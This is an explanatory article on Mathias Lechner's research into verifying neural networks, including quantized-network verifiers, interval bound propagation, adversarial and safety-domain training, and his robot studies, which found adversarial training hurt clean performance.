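# Mathias Lechner on neural network verification and robustness in robot learning

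## Lechner's career and the ideas his work builds on

Mathias Lechner is a computer scientist who works on neural networks that steer robots and vehicles, and on ways of proving how such networks behave. He received a bachelor's degree in 2016 and a master's in 2017 from the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien). His doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations*, lists the subject of these degrees as computer engineering, while his web page lists it as computer science. In September 2018 he joined the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria), where he completed his doctorate in 2022 under Thomas Henzinger, a specialist in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its requirements.

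In the thesis he thanks Radu Grosu, a professor at TU Wien, for persuading him to take up research and for introducing him to Henzinger and to Daniela Rus, a roboticist at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). His work on proofs comes mostly from Henzinger's group, and his work on robots and cars mostly from collaboration with Rus. Almost all of his work is joint, and Ramin Hasani and Alexander Amini are frequent co-authors on robotics. Đorđe Žikelić, a co-author on verification, shared a 2023 IST Austria award with Lechner for proofs of safety in machine learning systems that involve chance.

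Lechner, Hasani, Amini and Rus founded Liquid AI in 2023 to build small general-purpose models that run on phones, laptops and other devices. Liquid AI lists Lechner as its chief technology officer, and he is also a research affiliate at CSAIL, where he works with Rus.

In his academic work, Lechner keeps returning to the question of how anyone can know that a learned controller, a neural network that turns sensor readings into a robot's or vehicle's actions, will behave as intended. An engineer can audit ordinary software by reading the code, but a network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, and reading those explains very little. Instead, engineers usually hold back some of the data during training and test the network on it. Lechner points out that this only estimates average performance on data like the training data. He gives the example of a hypothetical network that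 sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels in desert, so the network learns to go by the background and gets a cow on a beach wrong. Held-back photographs from the same collection would mostly have the same backgrounds and would not expose the fault. A controller also runs in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes the next sensor reading, so errors can build up.

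### Attacks, and training against them

Neural networks can fail even on ordinary scenes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Lechner's thesis describes one for a mobile robot controlled by hand gestures. The robot's image network labels a camera picture "stop" with 98.7% confidence. After a change too faint to see without amplification, it labels the picture "speed up" with 99.9% confidence.

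The attack radius, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value, such as one pixel. Researchers often state it as a fraction of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, so a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel become up to eight steps brighter or darker. The attacker uses calculus to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss L, a number used in training that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The simplest attack moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. A stronger one, projected gradient descent, makes many smaller moves and brings the image back within the radius after each.

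The standard defence is to train on such images. Write f for the network, θ for its weights, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the n training examples with their correct answers. Standard training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss on the examples as they are:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average. For each example it considers every change δ in which no single value moves by more than ε, and it counts the worst loss that any of them produces:

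$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

(Lechner swaps the two Greek letters in his thesis.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the min-max form covers both attack and defence, after which it became the common way to state the problem. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation.

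If a trainer could compute the inner maximum exactly and drive it close to zero, that would give a guarantee for the examples it was computed on. Nobody can do this for a large network during training, so trainers run projected gradient descent and accept the worst point it finds. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that this method is reliable. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They also conceded that much worse, isolated points could exist that this kind of search does not find. Adversarial training therefore produces networks that are hard to attack but not proved safe.

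Adversarial training also tends to lower a network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. In 2022 Lechner cited a prize-winning adversarial training method that reached 89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, where standard training easily exceeds 96%. Both kinds of network have improved since, but the gap remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers with standard ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a radius of 8/255. The best standard model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the robust model misclassifies about thirteen times as many unaltered images.

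Part of that difference comes from the better designs of the best standard models, not from robustness. When Bunzel matched each robust CIFAR-10 model at this radius to a standard network of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points. That is still a large loss, and Lechner's 2021 paper on robot learning is about whether a robot can tolerate it.

### Quantized networks

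A controller has to run on the computer inside the robot, car or phone. Networks usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are precise but use a lot of memory and energy. A quantized network instead uses integers of a few bits, typically eight, for its weights and computations. In the scheme Lechner works with, each integer counts steps of 1/2^F, where F is the number of bits reserved for the fraction. With F = 4, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 16 = 4.8, which rounds to 5, so the network computes with 5/16 = 0.3125.

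Quantization saves a lot of energy and memory. Lechner's thesis gives rough energy figures for an older generation of chip, on which multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 4 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. Networks mostly multiply and then add, and quantized ones usually add in 32-bit integers, which takes 0.1 picojoules compared with 0.9 in floating point. On these figures, one multiply-and-add uses about a sixteenth as much energy in a quantized network. Google's first generation of custom AI chips could run only quantized networks, and the AI processors in phones and self-driving hardware often work best with them too. Quantization has since spread to language models. The text model in Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) has 1.7 billion weights and fits in about one gigabyte at 4-bit precision; at 16 bits per weight it would need more than three.

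The rounding usually has little effect on accuracy, but it makes the quantized network a different mathematical function from the original. A proof about the original network may therefore not hold for the quantized one, and his three papers on quantized networks start from this problem.

### Specifications and complete verifiers

Verifying a neural network means proving an exact statement about it, called a specification. A specification has the form "every input that meets one condition yields an output that meets another". Robustness can be written this way. For the gesture robot, a specification could require that every image within ε of a given picture gets the label "stop".

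Other specifications have no reference picture. A long-standing test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible advisories. A specification can rule out a particular advisory for a whole range of situations, for example every position and speed within certain limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still include the ACAS Xu networks among their benchmarks, with ten such specifications.

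Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves a specification or returns a counterexample, an input that violates it. One common way to build one is to translate the network's arithmetic into a logical formula, then add the input condition and the negation of the output condition, so that any values satisfying the formula describe a violation. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over numbers or bit strings can be made true, searches for such values. Any it finds are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the specification holds for every input in the region.

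Verifying a network can take a very long time. Many networks use the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU neuron can therefore behave in two ways, and in the worst case a verifier has to consider the combinations, whose number doubles with each added neuron. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 neurons, yet the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist.

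Verifiers have improved greatly since then, but a benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to the 2026 competition shows that verification is still difficult. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make proofs easier and gave a leading verifier 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness checks. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, at a radius of 8/255, clean accuracy was 57.19% and certified accuracy was 35.49%. Certified accuracy is robust accuracy in the strict sense, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out every attack within the radius.

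That 35% is far below the 75% in Bunzel's comparison at the same radius. The two figures come from different networks, so we can't conclude that the forty-point gap is entirely due to undiscovered attacks. The 75% is the share of pictures on which a standard set of four attacks failed. It isn't a guarantee, because another attack might succeed on those pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a radius of 8/255 allows each of them up to 17 settings, so the number of possible pictures can run to about 3,780 digits, and any attack tries only a tiny fraction of them.

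Stronger searches find counterexamples that weaker ones miss. The supplementary tables to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) include a classifier that correctly classified 48.4% of 1,000 photographs attacked with projected gradient descent. Its accuracy fell to 42.4% against the four-attack set on the same photographs and at the same radius, so it misclassified at least 60 photographs that it had classified correctly under the first attack. The VNN-COMP organizers also use SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers plant counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so a verifier that claims a proof for one of those cases has a bug.

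### Bounds from intervals

Interval bound propagation can produce a proof with much less computation than considering every combination of neurons. It passes ranges instead of single values through the network to obtain guaranteed bounds on the output. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where a is in [0.9, 1.1] and b is in [0.4, 0.6], its output must be in [1.2, 1.8].

- Doubling a gives the range [1.8, 2.2].
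- Negating b gives [−0.6, −0.4].
- Adding the lower ends and then the upper ends gives [1.2, 1.8].
- The whole range is positive, so ReLU leaves it alone, and the output lies in [1.2, 1.8].

A few lines of arithmetic prove that the network meets its specification, an output above 1, for infinitely many inputs. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

The bounds are sound, meaning that the true output always lies within them, but they can be too wide to settle the question. For example, if the network has a second neuron, ReLU(2a + b), with range [2.2, 2.8], and outputs the second neuron minus the first, the a terms cancel and leave 2b. The true output therefore lies in [0.8, 1.2], but interval arithmetic gives [0.4, 1.6] because it treats the two neurons as independent. If the specification requires an output above 0.5, the network satisfies it, but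 the method can return neither a proof nor a counterexample because the computed lower bound is 0.4. In a deep network, this excess width tends to grow from layer to layer.

One remedy is to split the input region. If a lies in [0.9, 1.0], the same arithmetic gives an output of at least 0.6, and the same bound holds for the other half, [1.0, 1.1]. The output therefore exceeds 0.5 in both halves, so the specification holds. Many complete verifiers use this approach, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, which splits regions repeatedly and computes tighter bounds than plain intervals give. However, the number of pieces can grow so large that the verifier times out again.

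The other remedy is to change the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledged that interval bounds "can be quite weak for general networks", and trained their networks so that the bounds were tight. Lechner and his co-authors have used intervals both to shrink the formulas they give to a solver for quantized networks and to train a robot's controller so that it provably avoids certain unsafe decisions.

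## Proving properties of quantized neural networks

Until 2020, an engineer who wanted assurance about a network quantized to several bits could either prove the specification for the original real-valued network and hope that it still held after rounding, or attack the quantized network and hope that the attacks missed nothing. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed that both approaches can give the wrong answer, and built the first complete verifier for such networks. Complete methods already existed for one-bit networks, but few people use networks of that kind.

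### Why a proof does not survive rounding

As bits are removed, a rounded number can land above its true value at one precision and below it at the next. For example, 5/16 (0.3125), rounded to the nearest available value, becomes 3/8 with three fractional bits (an exact tie, here rounded up), 1/4 with two, and 1/2 with one. A controller that brakes whenever this value is above 0.3 would brake at full precision, with three bits and with one bit, but not with two.

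The same thing happens inside networks. Giacobbe and colleagues built one with seven neurons in which the number 1/2 passes through three steps. The arithmetic truncates, dropping any fractional bits that do not fit.

| Step | Exact | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply 1/2 by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

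If the boundary between two classes lies between 1/4 and 3/8, the two-bit network assigns a different class from all the others. In the paper's example, an attacker can fool the two-bit version on one input but not the one-bit and three-bit versions, while on another input the attacker can fool those two but not the two-bit version. So a proof at one precision, including full precision, does not carry over to a higher or lower one.

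### Translating integer arithmetic for a solver

The verifier therefore has to reason about the integers that the hardware actually computes. It represents each number as a bit-vector, a string of bits of fixed length, and gives each neuron three equations:

- The neuron's sum equals its weights times its inputs, added up.
- Shifting that sum right by F places drops the surplus fractional bits, after which the neuron adds its bias, a constant.
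- A clamp replaces a negative result with zero and a result above a fixed cap with the cap.

The verifier combines these equations with the specification and passes the whole formula to Boolector, an SMT solver for bit-vectors.

The way a formula arranges long sums greatly affects verification time. A neuron that reads a small image may add 784 products. Hardware adds them one by one to a running total, and a formula that copies this has a chain of 783 additions, each depending on the one before. Giacobbe and colleagues split the sum in half, then each half again, and so on, so that no chain is longer than ten additions. The total stays the same because integers can be added in any order, as long as the variables are wide enough not to overflow. At 6 bits, this cut the median time per image from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. From 7 bits up, the chained version never finished within the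 16-hour limit, while the split version took a median of 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost nine hours at 10.

### What the first verifier found

The test network classified MNIST, a benchmark of small grey images of handwritten digits. Of its 890 neurons, 784 were inputs. Giacobbe and colleagues checked 300 test images, with an attack radius of one grey level for the first 200 and two for the rest. They verified the original real-valued network with Reluplex, an existing complete verifier, and kept the 244 images on which every method finished.

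At 6 bits, 25.0% of these images were vulnerable to attack on the quantized network, even though Reluplex had proved the original network robust on them. The share fell to 6.6% at 7 bits, 2.9% at 8 bits and 0.4% (one image) at 10 bits.

Most of the 25% seems to come from ordinary mistakes rather than vulnerability to attack. On the same 244 images, clean accuracy dropped from 94.7% for the original network to 73.4% at 6 bits, so the 6-bit network got 65 images wrong without any attack. Its robust accuracy was 69.7%, so an attacker could change its answer on only nine of the images it classified correctly. The paper's definition of robustness is slightly ambiguous, but judging from its totals, it seems to count images the network already gets wrong as attackable. If so, at least 52 of the 61 images that make up the 25% were misclassified even without an attack, and an ordinary accuracy test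 would have revealed the problem.

The 7-bit and 8-bit networks are better evidence for the value of exact verification, since their clean accuracy was within three points of the original network's. At 8 bits, seven images had a proof of robustness for the original network but a counterexample for the quantized one, though the published figures don't show how many of the seven were misclassified even without perturbation. Attacks alone were also unreliable, since a gradient-based attack adapted to quantized networks missed four vulnerable images at 7 bits. On the question in the paper's title, 7 bits were enough for clean accuracy above 90%, but robust accuracy above 90% required 9 bits.

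In a second experiment, which involved no attacker, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network on the records of 1,000 students to predict a mathematics score out of 100. They then asked how much the predictions could differ for two students identical except for gender. They put two copies of the network into one formula and raised the permitted gap until the solver proved that no pair exceeded it. The proved bound was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 16 at 8, 17 at 7 and 22 at 6. The average error on test data stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so checking that figure alone would not have revealed the change. This is one small network, and the bound covers any conceivable pair of students, not just pairs in the data. Still, the result is easier to interpret than the 25%, because lost accuracy can't explain it.

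### How hard the problem is

Verifiers for quantized networks handled much smaller networks than verifiers for real-valued ones. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) asked whether this was because the tools were immature or because the problem was harder. They proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification may use logical operations on bit-vectors. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, harder problems too.

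The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about a network. The problem is to decide whether statements such as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ" are true when each variable is 0 or 1.

1. Write the possible cases of x side by side as one number, 01. The network produces this number as a constant.
2. Let the network's free input be another two-bit number, which gives the chosen y for each case.
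3. Let the specification compare the two numbers bit by bit and demand a difference in every position.

The input 10 passes, so the statement is true. In general, if k variables are preceded by "for every", there are 2^k cases, and the network needs integers 2^k bits wide. It builds the required patterns of zeros and ones by shifting and adding. The written description of the whole construction stays short because it only has to include the width, and 2^k has k + 1 digits in binary.

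The theorem is also far from practice here, because twenty such variables would require integers more than a million bits wide, while real quantized networks use about four to ten bits. Henzinger and colleagues noted that their specification language is more expressive than most applications need. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) later showed that with linear specifications, which are enough for robustness, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks. It is also NP-complete with bit-vector specifications if the network's weights are already stored in the quantized format. The complexity rises to PSPACE only when bit-vector specifications are combined with a full-precision network and a separately stated bit-width. Alsmann and colleagues proved that this case is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point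 arithmetic, which Lechner's papers use.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain why checking the robustness of an 8-bit classifier takes so long. Henzinger and colleagues also gave a more practical reason, which is that linear programming handles the straight pieces of a real-valued ReLU network well but becomes extremely inefficient when rounding turns each piece into a staircase.

### Shrinking the formula

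The same paper reduced the solver's work in three ways. Before building the formula, the verifier runs interval arithmetic through the quantized network to find the range of values each neuron can take.

- **Simpler clamps.** If a neuron's range shows that it can never be negative or never reach the cap, the verifier deletes that branch from the formula.
- **Narrower variables.** By the standard rule, a sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers needs 23 bits. If the intervals show that the sum always lies between −100 and 300, ten bits are enough.
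- **Reused products.** If the formula already contains 3x, it can obtain 6x by shifting 3x one place, without another multiplication.

Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters. On MNIST at ε = 1, the new verifier solved all 99 instances and the old one solved 92. At ε = 4, the new one solved 54 and the old one solved 1. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, the new verifier solved 18 instances at ε = 4 and the old one solved none.

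The median runtime on MNIST fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a speed-up of about 560 times. The paper's headline figure of three orders of magnitude comes from a comparison with the original 2020 set-up, which had a median of 8,803 seconds. Part of that larger gain came from replacing Boolector's SAT solver, which searches over individual bits. These medians exclude instances that timed out, which probably understates the improvement, since the new verifier's median includes harder instances that the old one never finished.

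Almost all of the gain came from simplifying the clamps. With all three techniques on, the verifier solved 318 MNIST instances. It solved only 88 without the simpler clamps and 107 without the interval analysis. It solved 315 without narrower variables, in less total time, and 316 without reused products. Henzinger and colleagues suspected that narrowing variables and reusing products tie variables together in ways that hamper Boolector's quick initial search.

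### Training a network to be provable

The improved solver was still working on networks that had not been trained to make proofs easier. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) addressed this by changing the training in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*. Gowal and colleagues had already trained real-valued networks to have tight interval bounds, and the new method does the same for quantized networks by accounting for rounding during training.

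For each input to a neuron, write μⱼ for the middle of its range and rⱼ for half the width. With weights wᵢⱼ and bias bᵢ, the neuron's sum has middle and half-width

$$\mu_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mu_j+b_i,\qquad r_i=\sum_j |w_{ij}|\,r_j$$

so it must lie between μᵢ − rᵢ and μᵢ + rᵢ. The method then scales, rounds and clamps both ends as the integer network would. The bounds stay valid because none of these steps can reverse the order of two numbers. At the output, the training loss compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each other class, and adds up the overlaps. A loss of zero means that the network is provably robust on that example.

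Rounding makes training difficult because the slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the weights. Lechner and colleagues used the standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the output but treats the slope of the rounding function as 1 when computing the gradient.

Their verifier starts with the full box of permitted inputs and computes output bounds for it. If the bounds prove robustness, it discards the box. Otherwise, it searches the box for a counterexample with projected gradient descent. If it finds none, it cuts the box in two along its widest side and adds both halves to the list of boxes to check. On a quantized network this procedure always ends, because the inputs are integers and repeated cutting arrives at single points. It can take a very long time, since at ε = 4 each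 of the 784 pixels has up to nine possible values, and Lechner and colleagues stopped after 20 seconds per image. Unlike an SMT solver, the whole procedure runs on a graphics processor.

At ε = 4, certified accuracy was 95.6% on MNIST and 59.8% on Fashion-MNIST, against 53% and 36% for the previous paper. The results are not directly comparable because the networks and test samples differed. The new networks were larger 8-bit convolutional ones, trained to be provable and checked on the full test sets. The previous paper used a fully connected 6-bit network without such training and checked it on a small sample. The split-and-search step contributed little, reducing the share of undecided Fashion-MNIST images at ε = 4 only from 19.23% to 18.51%. Lechner and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from the training.

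The method performed poorly on CIFAR-10, where the results depended on weight decay, which penalizes large weights. With weak decay, clean accuracy was 83.1% but certified accuracy was 0%. Strong decay raised certified accuracy to 22.4% at ε = 4 but lowered clean accuracy to 30.0%.

Lechner and colleagues traced this to the clamp. The ranges in an interval computation are wider than the values in an ordinary run, so their ends hit zero or the cap much more often. Beyond those limits the clamp is flat, so the gradient is zero and the neuron stops learning. Real-valued ReLU networks have no upper cap, so the problem at that end is specific to quantization. Lechner and colleagues suggested letting the cap adapt to the intervals during training.

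Later results on CIFAR-10 are better. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) re-implemented the method with a seven-layer network and got a clean accuracy of 64.5% and a certified accuracy of 56.9% at a radius of 2/255. At 8/255, the figures were 32.6% and 20.8%. Their own method, CACTUS, treats rounding as a small change to the weights and trains against the worst such change. It reached 49.4% clean and 28.8% certified accuracy at 8/255.

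Xu and Singh also quantized a network to 8 bits after training it with a leading certified training method that did not prepare it for rounding. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 35.1% to 1.1%. They certified their networks with α,β-CROWN, which was designed for real-valued arithmetic, so these certificates may not account for every rounding step in an integer computation.

### Larger networks and newer questions

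Researchers have since mostly turned to related problems where verification scales more easily. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who tampers with memory instead of the input. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the next row, and flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight of 85 changes it to −43. Their verifier either proves that no such flip changes the network's answer or finds one that does. It first computes quick bounds, then passes unresolved cases to an exact solver.

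Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, at 4 to 8 bits. The largest was far bigger than the 2020 digit classifier, which had 96 hidden neurons. However, only the weights in Zhang's networks are quantized and the calculations run in floating point, so this is not the bit-exact task that Lechner and his co-authors took on.

Another approach is to bound how much the quantized network's output can differ from the original's. If someone has proved the original safe with a margin larger than that bound, the quantized network is safe too. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, compute such bounds with zonotopes, which are ranges that keep track of shared terms. Unlike plain intervals, zonotopes allow the a terms in (2a + b) − (2a − b) to cancel.

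They tested ten of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. For the smallest input region, their tighter version gave bounds with an average width of 1.4, compared with 8.5 for the best earlier method of the same kind, and took about a tenth of a second. For the largest region, its bounds were wider than the earlier method's, averaging 706 compared with 435. Debbas and colleagues still describe the exact methods, including Lechner's, as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

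Proofs can also fail to match what the hardware computes for networks that use ordinary 32-bit floating point, which rounds after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports discrepancies large enough to invalidate many published safety proofs. Integers are easier in one respect, because the order of addition doesn't affect their sums. With floating point, the balanced sums that made the 2020 verifier practical would change the answer. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for the proof checker Lean, keeps proofs about real numbers separate from an explicit model of finite-precision arithmetic.

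None of these verifiers can come close to handling language models, so the evidence on them comes from testing. Xu and Singh cite work from 2022 and 2023 in which models with 175 billion parameters predicted text just as well with 8-bit multiplication, and storing weights in 3 or 4 bits caused almost no loss of accuracy. These results are averages, so they don't show whether quantization changes a language model's behaviour on rare inputs. The grade predictor's test error was also an average, and it barely changed while the bound on the predictor's gender gap rose.

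## Why adversarial training was judged not ready for robots

A robustness proof deals with one input at a time, and the network's answer is either right or wrong. In written comments for TechTalks' 2021 article *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots*, Lechner argued that this isn't enough for a robot, because it also matters where the errors fall and how far they are from the right answer.

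The article gives the example of two networks that both err 5% of the time and make several decisions a second. If one network's errors are scattered, the next decision usually corrects the mistake, but if the other makes its errors in a row, the robot may crash. The severity of an error also matters. Mistaking a truck for a car and mistaking it for a pedestrian each count as one error, but the second could be much more dangerous. Lechner concluded that in most applications clean accuracy should take priority over robustness.

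He was commenting on a paper about a small mobile robot. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) counted a loss above a threshold η as an error and sorted a controller's errors into three types.

- **Transient error:** the loss is above η at one input and below η at every other input close by. For example, a steering network misreads a single camera frame.
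- **Systematic error:** the loss is above η on every input, as when a steering network always pulls to the left.
- **Conditional error:** the average loss is above η in one region of inputs and below η elsewhere. A network that steers well by day and badly at night has this fault.

### Safety-domain training and its theorem

Lechner and colleagues generalized adversarial training so that an engineer can make demands other than robustness, such as "never drive forward when something is right in front". In safety-domain training, the engineer supplies k sets of inputs, D₁ to D_k, each with a required answer zᵢ. The network then minimizes

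$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \max_{\tilde{x}\in D_i} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\,z_i\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, the second is the average worst-case loss over the safety domains, and λ sets the balance between them. Dropping the first term and making each domain the set of inputs within ε of one training example gives adversarial training. As before, a trainer can use projected gradient descent or interval bounds for the worst case. Training is supposed to continue until the worst-case loss in every domain is at most a chosen threshold δ.

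The paper's main theorem is that, after such training, the average loss inside the safety domains is no higher than the average loss outside them. The proof has three steps.

1. Inside a domain, the loss can't exceed the worst loss there, which is at most δ.
2. Outside the domains, the expected loss is at least the ordinary training loss, on the assumption that a network does no better on new data than on its training data.
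3. The ordinary training loss is at least δ.

The paper assumes only that the sum of both terms is at least δ, so the third step doesn't follow. Suppose δ is 0.1, λ is 1, the ordinary loss is 0.03 and the worst-case term is 0.08. The sum is 0.11, so the assumption holds, but the proof then shows only that the loss is at most 0.1 inside and at least 0.03 outside, and either could be larger. The proof is easy to repair by assuming that the ordinary loss alone is at least δ.

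A more serious problem is that the theorem compares two regions for one network, while the paper's conclusion requires comparing two ways of training. Suppose standard training gives average losses of 0.5 inside the domains and 0.2 outside, and safety-domain training gives 0.1 and 0.15. These losses are consistent with the theorem, even though safety-domain training gives a lower average loss in both regions.

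The paper also gives a theoretical argument about two networks, which assumes that distant examples don't influence each other and that retraining changes little. Under these assumptions, any input on which safety-domain training does worse must lie near the edge of a domain. (The printed inequality puts such inputs far from the domains, but the assumptions support the paper's wording, not the inequality.) The argument shows where damage could occur but not that any does, so the case against adversarial training depends on the experiments. Lechner told TechTalks that the theoretical contributions were "limited" and that they suggest adversarial training re-weights different parts of the data.

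### The robot study

The robot had four wheels, a camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with a laser. A hand gesture switched it on, and it was then supposed to follow the person from about a metre away until another gesture switched it off. One network recognised the gestures, and another turned each LiDAR scan into one of seven movements. Lechner and colleagues tested every version of both networks in seven scenarios, with no attacker present.

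Lechner and his colleagues trained the gesture network at attack radii of 0, 1 and 2 out of 255 and counted the misread gestures that switched the robot on or off.

| Gesture network | ε = 0 (standard) | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on validation images | 98.4% | 92.8% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy on attacked training images | 99.7% (no attack) | 52.0% | 32.5% |
| Unwanted mode changes in seven scenarios | 2 | 2 | 18 |

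Unlike in the 5% example, scattered errors can do harm here, because the gesture network switches the robot between modes and one misread frame can leave it in the wrong one. Lechner and colleagues classed the 18 errors as transient because they were spread across the scenarios, although 15 of them occurred in just four of the seven scenarios.

The network trained at ε = 1 made as many errors as the standard one, though with counts this low a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed. At ε = 2 the training failed even on the training data, where the network classified only 32.5% of the attacked images correctly, about as many as it would by guessing among three classes. Its 18 errors therefore reflect a failed attempt at robustness, and a successful one might have led to fewer. One likely reason for the failure is that the team retrained only the last few layers of an existing image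 network.

Lechner and his coauthors trained the LiDAR network using safety-domain training with interval bounds. The domains covered 240 of the scan's 541 rays. At each level, the network had to avoid all three forward movements whenever the table's condition for that level held.

| Safety level | Condition | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (standard training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
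| 1 | Three neighbouring rays read at most 20 cm, all others at most 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One ray reads at most 20 cm, all others at most 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One ray reads at most 20 cm, all others at most 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 network failed at driving around boxes and down a narrow hallway, and the level 2 network failed at both of those and at a gate. These errors look conditional, since they all happened during forward movement, close to the edge of the safety domains.

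The standard network passed every test, yet an attack on its LiDAR readings made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other networks provably can't do that for scans within their domains. But those domains exclude every scan in which any ray reads more than 3 m, or 4 m at level 3.

Accuracy on the training data fell from 97.1% at level 2 to 57.3% at level 3. The drop probably has more to do with interval bounds than with safety, since the two levels differ only in how far away the background may be, which should hardly matter to a robot with an obstacle at 20 cm. Most likely, the wider input ranges made the bounds too loose to train with.

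The study is also small, with one pass-or-fail result per scenario. A drop from seven passes to five could easily be due to chance, though a drop from seven to none is unlikely to be.

The most important objection is that runs without an attacker can measure only the drawbacks of making a network robust. Lechner told TechTalks that the team never saw the standard network crash the robot, which in his view "questions the whole point" of adversarial training. That is a good argument if nobody will attack the robot, but it can't settle whether adversarial training is worthwhile when somebody might.

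As a rough calculation, suppose the standard network always fails when attacked and never fails otherwise, while the level 1 network fails in two scenarios out of seven whether or not it is attacked. The standard network is then the better choice unless attacks occur in more than 29% of runs. If a crash is ten times as bad as failing to get down a hallway, the break-even point drops to about 3%. Few robots face even that many attacks today, so the paper's practical advice was reasonable in 2021. But the advice relies on a guess about how often robots are attacked, which the experiments didn't test.

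### The retest

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), Lechner, Amini and colleagues checked whether newer methods changed this conclusion. They trained 456 models on three tasks. The methods included larger networks, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

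In the driving task, networks trained on human driving in summer and winter steered a simulated car from camera images. Each model drove 100 runs in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most of the standard models completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No model adversarially trained with large attack radii drove safely, although the largest convolutional network and the vision transformer performed best. Adversarial training also made driving much worse in conditions the models hadn't trained on, especially autumn. With far more runs than the robot study, this is strong evidence that adversarial training worsens normal driving, but again the models weren't tested under attack.

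For the gesture task, the team collected 459 new pictures that resembled real use. They measured robust accuracy separately, on validation images attacked at a radius of ε = 8. This time they retrained every layer. After training at ε = 2, the design that had failed at that radius in 2021 reached 55.3% robust accuracy against the ε = 8 attack.

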